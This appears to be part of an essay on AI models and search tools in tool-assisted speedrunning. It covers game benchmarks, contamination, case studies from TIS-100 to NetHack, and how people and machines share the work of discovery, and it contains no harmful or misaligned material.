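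Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the ranking. Both solved all 55 puzzles and found new points on 11. Opus 5.5 found 72 new points and Astra found 32, but Astra came slightly closer to the players' records on average. On a scale where 100 means matching those records, Astra scored 78.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 77.2, a difference within the margin of error. Five of the 16 models found no new points. The number of puzzles a model solved was a poor predictor of how many it improved on. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles and found new points on one, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 and found new points on five.

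Players improved on most of the models' programs within days of seeing them, so most of those programs weren't optimal. This also suggests that the models had found useful starting points that players had missed for ten years.

One likely reason for the better results is that a *TIS-100* solution has at most 180 lines, and a model can reason about what each line does. A run of *Pokémon* has 160,000 frames, and an early change can alter every later random event. But the models were also newer. GLM 5.3 is the only one in both benchmarks, and it found new points on just one puzzle, so the two sets of results can't show how much of the difference comes from the task.

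### Published strategies in the training data

*LMGAME-BENCH* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with using popular games to test language models: unreliable vision, sensitivity to the wording of instructions, and contamination, meaning the model may have seen material about the game during training. Memorized knowledge can also mislead a model. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for tea in a version of *Pokémon* that requires a soft drink, apparently because it confused two editions.

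Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure contamination by comparing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, which they consider consistent with the popular game having appeared in the training data. The evidence is weak because, with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. No model improved the *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, so that ranking also depends on tiny differences. The largest improvement was on the unfamiliar game, the opposite of what one would expect if memorized routes helped a lot. A better sign of contamination is that every model improved the *Pokémon* run at least slightly, while four broke every run they submitted for *Tuxemon*, but the two seeds came from different sources and the games differ in many other ways.

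*TIS-100 Bench* has a better defence, because a new frontier point can't be a copy of anything on the leaderboard that Wincon froze on 15 October. The model might still have started from a program it remembered, since players' programs have been public for years and withholding the leaderboard doesn't prove that the model has never seen them.

### How long the results stay true

The limits on time and attempts are partly a matter of cost, and they make a low score harder to interpret, because a model that fails in 200 attempts or 45 minutes might succeed with more. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, reports something similar from a test in which models have one hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft*. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice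 games it had played against strong opponents. This is only a correlation, and better models may choose to practise more, but it fits the effect of extra tests in *SuperTux*.

Rankings can change within weeks. In the September version, *StarSkirmish Bench*, Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied for first place. In mid-October, Astra was clearly first, GPT-6.1 Sol was second, and Opus 5.5 was tied for third with two other models. McPheeters had meanwhile changed the software that runs the models, their reasoning settings and the scoring.

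The two versions of the *SPEEDRUNBENCH* paper also report different results. In the earlier one, GLM 5.2 finished *SuperTux* from scratch in 2,405 frames and Gemini 3.7 Flash never finished. In the later one, Gemini finished in 1,951 frames and GLM 5.2 never did. The earlier version also reports that Kimi K3 shortened the *Pokémon* run by 24.4%, mostly by avoiding the defeat in the gym, while the later one reports no improvement above 1%. Either the setup changed between versions or single runs vary a great deal, so it would be unwise to read much into which model came first.

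The models become outdated just as fast. Fujinuma and colleagues tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol in a paper from October 2026, and *TIS-100 Bench* used their successors in early November. The October paper describes ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no stated rules, as a challenge for the best models. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on it with a special test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The *SuperTux* and *Super Mario Land* runs were already within 7% and 3% of the live records, so a newer model with the same number of tests could plausibly beat both. Comparing runs with the best TAS of each level instead of the live record would be a harder test.

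## Who finds what: people and machines compared case by case

The researchers behind *SPEEDRUNBENCH* chose the goal, and the agents spent most of their turns adjusting inputs. Those are only two of the jobs that can go into a discovery. It helps to separate five:

- **Choosing the goal:** deciding what counts as a good run.
- **Noticing an anomaly:** seeing that the game did something unexpected.
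- **Explaining it:** working out the cause well enough to predict when it will happen again.
- **Restricting the search:** deciding which inputs are worth trying.
- **Tuning the inputs:** finding the exact frames, positions or clicks that work best.

Different people often do these jobs. In the SNES version of *Prince of Persia*, somebody posted the warp glitch on YouTube, other players worked out which spots led to which levels, and Challenger tuned the run. Cook, Charity and colleagues point out in *We Call This Controller Skip* (2025) that players often find glitches by accident and may not see a use for them. Many improvements don't use a glitch, so some of the cases below don't involve the second and third jobs.

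### *Grid Game*: the same idea with a faster program

In *Grid Game*, a small browser game, the player clicks one cell of a board to set off a chain reaction, and longer reactions score more points. A run takes one click and lasts three frames, so the author only has to find a good board and the best cell to click on it.

For an earlier run, zapkt spent about a week modifying the tools to test 1.3 million clicks on 5,500 boards, or about 236 per board. The best result was barely 4,000 points. In August 2026, zapkt had an AI model rewrite the game in C and add a search program, which took "a LOT of prompting" and a good deal of frustration (zapkt, 2026, *Submission #10697*). The new program searched over a billion boards in less than 24 hours, or at least 11,000 per second. It found many scores above 5,000, the best being 5,800.

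zapkt chose the goal and restricted the search. The program tried a few clicks on each board and did a full search only if one of them looked promising, with a cutoff of 2,000 or 3,000 points. zapkt ran several copies with different settings, from one that searched every board thoroughly to one that moved on very quickly. The AI's contribution was speed. zapkt had already thought of searching boards by brute force, and the rewritten game made it possible to search about 180,000 times as many.

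An error in the rewritten game could have made the program miss good boards, but it couldn't have produced a false record, because the submitted click has to work in the original game. The cutoff could also exclude a board with one excellent click among many poor ones. zapkt thinks a full search of the roughly 2.1 billion possible boards would take days or weeks and probably wouldn't find a much better score.

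### *Flooder*: a search done by hand

*Flooder* is a Game Boy Color puzzle in which the player floods a board with one color after another until the whole board is one color. Cephla had used a brute-force script to help find the run that held the published record. In August 2026 Cephla solved the same board without the script, using two fewer moves and finishing in 312 frames, 13 fewer than before.

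In *Submission #10698*, Cephla (2026) calls the new method "a very partial breadth-first search". At each step, Cephla counted how many new cells each color would add. If the best two colors were within one cell of each other, Cephla also counted how many cells the next move could add and gave each color a bonus equal to the square root of that number. Suppose red adds six cells now and four on the next move, while blue adds five now and 16 next. Red scores 6 + √4 = 8 and blue scores 5 + √16 = 9, so blue is the better choice.

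A first attempt took 316 frames. For the second, Cephla looked three moves ahead when looking two ahead didn't identify a best move, and relied on judgment near the end, when the counts no longer helped. Cephla also tried to avoid pairs of colors that are three button presses apart in the menu, because the total time depends on button presses as well as the number of moves.

Cephla was carrying out an algorithm by hand, and says that a program would probably have done it better, so this result does not show human insight beating a machine. Cephla gained by choosing a better rule for what to try. The earlier script was not searching everything, since it found no solution for another board, number 102, which Cephla has since solved by hand, although 26 frames slower.

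Cephla also restricted the search by working out that the value at one memory address on the fifth frame after the player presses Start determines the board. Cephla had hoped that waiting on the title screen would eventually produce a board solvable in under 15 moves, but concluded that the board from pressing Start on frame 196 was very likely the best available.

### *Plants vs. Zombies*: 173 frames in the last level

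The Nintendo DS version of *Plants vs. Zombies* has 18 puzzle levels with an ending. berrimeow had published a run that completed them all in 42,601 frames. In October 2026 mhyyyyyy cut this to 42,428 with help from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Submission #10789* (mhyyyyyy and berrimeow, 2026) describes the use of scripts that tried variations of the inputs, along with screenshots and replays in the emulator.

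The first 17 levels are unchanged. In the last one, the improvement came in three steps:

| Change | Frames saved |
|---|---|
| Plant two mushrooms in the opposite order, in the same places | 6 |
| Hold up one jumping zombie until another catches up, so that one Squash (a plant that crushes zombies) kills both, and use the spare Squash elsewhere | 147 |
| Use both Squashes earlier and rearrange some mushrooms | 20 |

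mhyyyyyy never found out why the first change works. It may alter when the mushrooms fire or which random numbers the game draws. Somebody, or some script, noticed the saving, and nobody explained it. The run didn't need an explanation, but without one, it is hard to tell where else the same trick might help.

The 147-frame saving depends on a plan that makes sense within the game's ordinary rules. The notes credit the research jointly to mhyyyyyy and the model, so it is unclear which of them thought of the plan.

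All the savings are in the last level, probably because nothing comes after it. Changes in an earlier level can alter the layouts of later ones. mhyyyyyy found a way to save eight frames in the first level but couldn't turn it into a faster run of even three levels, and a saving in another level also failed later in the run. The agents that tried to shorten *Tuxemon* and *SuperTux* had the same difficulty.

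ThorWeb (2026), in *Submission #10790*, made a similar improvement in *Tetris* on the NES, in a mode that ends after a set number of lines. ThorWeb used language models, reverse engineering, automatic solvers and an emulator-based search, and says that not all of them contributed to the result. The first 1,671 frames come from a run published in 2020. After that, different button timing changes the random numbers, so the last L-shaped piece appears five frames sooner. Placing it also takes one frame less, for a total saving of six frames.

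### How Antithesis searched *Tetris*

Antithesis, a software-testing company, has long trained new engineers by having them use its system to play NES games. Its staff wrote the accounts below about their own product, so the accounts are better evidence of how the searches worked than of how those searches compare with others.

Grieser (2026), in *My quest to see all of Tetris*, explains how the system branches from saved states. It keeps complete snapshots only now and then, but it records every input. Suppose there is a snapshot at frame 10,000 and the program wants to continue from frame 10,240. It loads the snapshot, replays the 240 recorded inputs, and arrives at exactly the right state. From there:

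1. A component called the tactic generates a short burst of random inputs.
2. The emulator runs them, and a script reads chosen memory values after each frame.
3. A component called the strategy compares the results with the current goal, remembers the interesting states and picks where to continue.

One copy of the program normally feeds 32 emulated consoles at once. Antithesis's system can return to any moment it has recorded, whereas SMBbot went back mainly when Mario died.

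Engineers have to define which game states the search strategy should favor. For *Super Mario Bros.*, Antithesis had it maximize Mario's horizontal position, which works because the levels mostly run from left to right. Antithesis' *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes how the engineers instead divided that game's map into 32-pixel squares and sent the search towards squares it had rarely visited. *Tetris* has neither a map nor an ending, so Grieser first had to decide what beating it meant.

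Antithesis had considered Tetris beaten since 2021 and named a conference room after it, but teenagers later got further. On 6 October 2024, 16-year-old Michael Artiaga, known as dogplayingtetris, became the first person to play through level 255 and return to level 0, which players call a rebirth. Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?* reports that this took 81 minutes and 3,300 cleared lines. In early 2026, Grieser made a rebirth the new goal.

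The work went through four rounds. In the third, called Project 999999, the team settled on an objective function that got the search to level 160, where it stuck. The fourth round reached the rebirth. At first the search chose a column and a rotation for each piece and then pressed down. Adding a small chance that the piece would move sideways as it fell made the search progress much faster, although pieces rarely slid into gaps that way. An untested explanation is that the extra button presses changed the game's random numbers, which gave the search a wider choice of future pieces.

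Artiaga had played a version patched to prevent a known crash, according to Destructoid's *US teen becomes the first known player to complete Tetris*. Grieser used the original game, where a run has to avoid the crash, but the result may still fail on a real NES. Biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* describes an earlier run by quad8 that reached level 256 in FCEUX without disabling the crash. When Vi Grey played the same inputs on a console, the game crashed at level 160. Antithesis also used FCEUX, so only a console replay can show whether its rebirth has the same problem.

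### NetHack and the move to AI agents

NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent. To win, the hero has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, climb back out and cross several further worlds to offer it at the right altar. Paul Ryan began working on NetHack for Antithesis in 2020. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the system now finds a winning run within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. The median time for those wins is under two minutes.

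Ryan and his co-authors liken their system to a programming language for incomplete instructions. A person writes part of the task, for example that the hero should reach the next staircase alive, and the search works out every step and fight. In the *Tetris* project, engineers did the equivalent of writing these instructions and revised them when the search got stuck. For NetHack, Antithesis eventually gave this job to AI agents, which can steer the search to a win in as little as 30 seconds.

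Here a language model restricts the search, which people did before, while random trials still tune the inputs. People chose NetHack and the goal of winning it.

Ryan and colleagues contrast their results with wins by hand-written bots and AI models, most recently GPT-6 Astra, which needed lucky seeds and easy starting characters. The comparison favors the search because it can undo a fatal mistake, as a TAS author can, while a bot in an ordinary game can't.

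### Who did each job

"Players" means the wider community had already set the goal, and a dash means that the result involved no known anomaly.

| Case | Goal | Noticing | Explaining | Restricting | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grid Game* | zapkt | – | – | zapkt | Program written by AI |
| *Flooder* | Cephla | – | – | Cephla | Cephla |
| *Plants vs. Zombies* | Players | Unclear | Nobody | Unclear | Scripts, mhyyyyyy and AI |
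| *Tetris*, fixed number of lines | Players | – | – | ThorWeb and AI | Search program |
| *Tetris* rebirth | Players | – | – | Engineers | Random search |
| NetHack | Engineers | Unclear | Unclear | Engineers, then AI agents | Random search |

### Do machines only tune what people conceive?

In 2021, eien86 used Jaffar on every level of *Prince of Persia*, so Cook and colleagues were already overstating their case in 2025 when they described tool-assisted speedruns as handmade and "not guided by AI search". A more careful claim is that people supply the ideas and programs only find the best timing. This describes *Grid Game* well, and also eien86's run, in which the program refined a route that people had worked out.

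The main difficulty for this view is that programs produce tricks nobody suggested. JaffarPlus found inputs that ended whole levels of the NES *Prince of Persia* early. For *Super Mario Bros.*, Antithesis gave its search only Mario's position and the current level, and the search still found ways through walls. A program called StackRabbit reached level 237 in a modified version of *Tetris* before the game crashed. Fortune (2024) credits the program with helping players map where a crash could occur, and they then used that map to beat the game.

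Defenders of the careful version can reply that a program can produce an anomaly without noticing it. A program that maximizes Mario's horizontal position scores a trip through a wall like any other gain. Somebody has to look at the result, recognize that Mario shouldn't be able to do that, and ask what else it might be good for. This describes these search programs fairly, but it may not hold for a language model that reads code.

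Security research offers a better measurement than any speedrun does. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli generates test programs automatically and watches for faults, and BigSleep is built on a language model. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. That percentage tends to be too low, and the overlap was roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. By either estimate, each tool can find many faults that the other misses.

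BigSleep's results show that a program based on a language model can find faults in real software, but not that it would be good at glitch hunting. A vulnerability counts as a discovery as soon as somebody reports it, while a glitch is useful only if it shortens a run, and finding that use may take someone who knows the whole route.

The evidence better supports the alternative view, that the boundary moves as code, computing power and models improve. zapkt's two searches are the clearest example, because the person, the game and the idea stayed the same while the programming became much easier. In NetHack, agents took over work that engineers had done for years. In *TIS-100*, models found programs that players had missed for a decade. But progress doesn't always mean handing more work to machines. In *Flooder*, Cephla improved the result by taking back a job that a badly designed script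 had been doing.

In none of these cases did a machine choose the goal. This is only weak evidence that machines can't, because a speedrun record is meaningful only if players agree on what they are timing. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people or machines do the noticing and explaining. A complete log of an AI-assisted project, with every suggestion attributed to the person or the model, would help settle it, and mhyyyyyy's 147 frames would have been a good test case.

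### Who counts as the author

TASVideos has no official guidelines for co-authorship, but under its movie rules, anyone who directly provides input should get credit unless they decline it. Someone who improves a published run has to credit its author if they work from that author's file or copy the run's artistic choices, but not if they only use the same time-saving tricks.

mhyyyyyy followed this rule by listing berrimeow, whose inputs make up the first 17 levels, as a co-author. ThorWeb kept about three quarters of an existing file and thanked its authors in the notes, but was the only author listed when the run went in. Under the rule, the earlier authors should probably be listed too.

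Neither the November 2025 copy of the movie rules nor TASVideos' *Rules* for site users, last edited in December 2025, has a policy on AI-made runs. The phrase "anyone who directly provides input" doesn't settle whether a model could count, since whoever wrote it was presumably thinking of people. zapkt, mhyyyyyy and ThorWeb all disclosed their use of AI and listed only people as authors. All three runs were new submissions awaiting a ruling from the site's judges, so they don't show how TASVideos treats such work.

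### The searches nobody publishes

These cases can show that a method worked at least once, but not how often it works. People submit a run when they have saved time. Someone who spends a weekend prompting a model and gets nothing has no file to submit, and usually no reason to write about it. The same three submissions might have appeared whether three people had tried AI assistance or three hundred had.

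The published notes mention a few failures, such as Cephla's script on board 102 and mhyyyyyy's eight frames in the first level, but these come from projects that succeeded. The cases are also a tiny sample, since TASVideos published 62 runs in September 2026 alone, according to Darkman425 (2026) in *Load State*.

The size of a saving is also hard to interpret because it depends on how thoroughly people had optimized the earlier run as well as on the new method. Saving six frames in a much-studied game could be a greater achievement than saving 173 in a run that only one person had worked on. A fair comparison of people and machines would require picking the games in advance, giving both sides the same starting files and a similar amount of time, and publishing every attempt.
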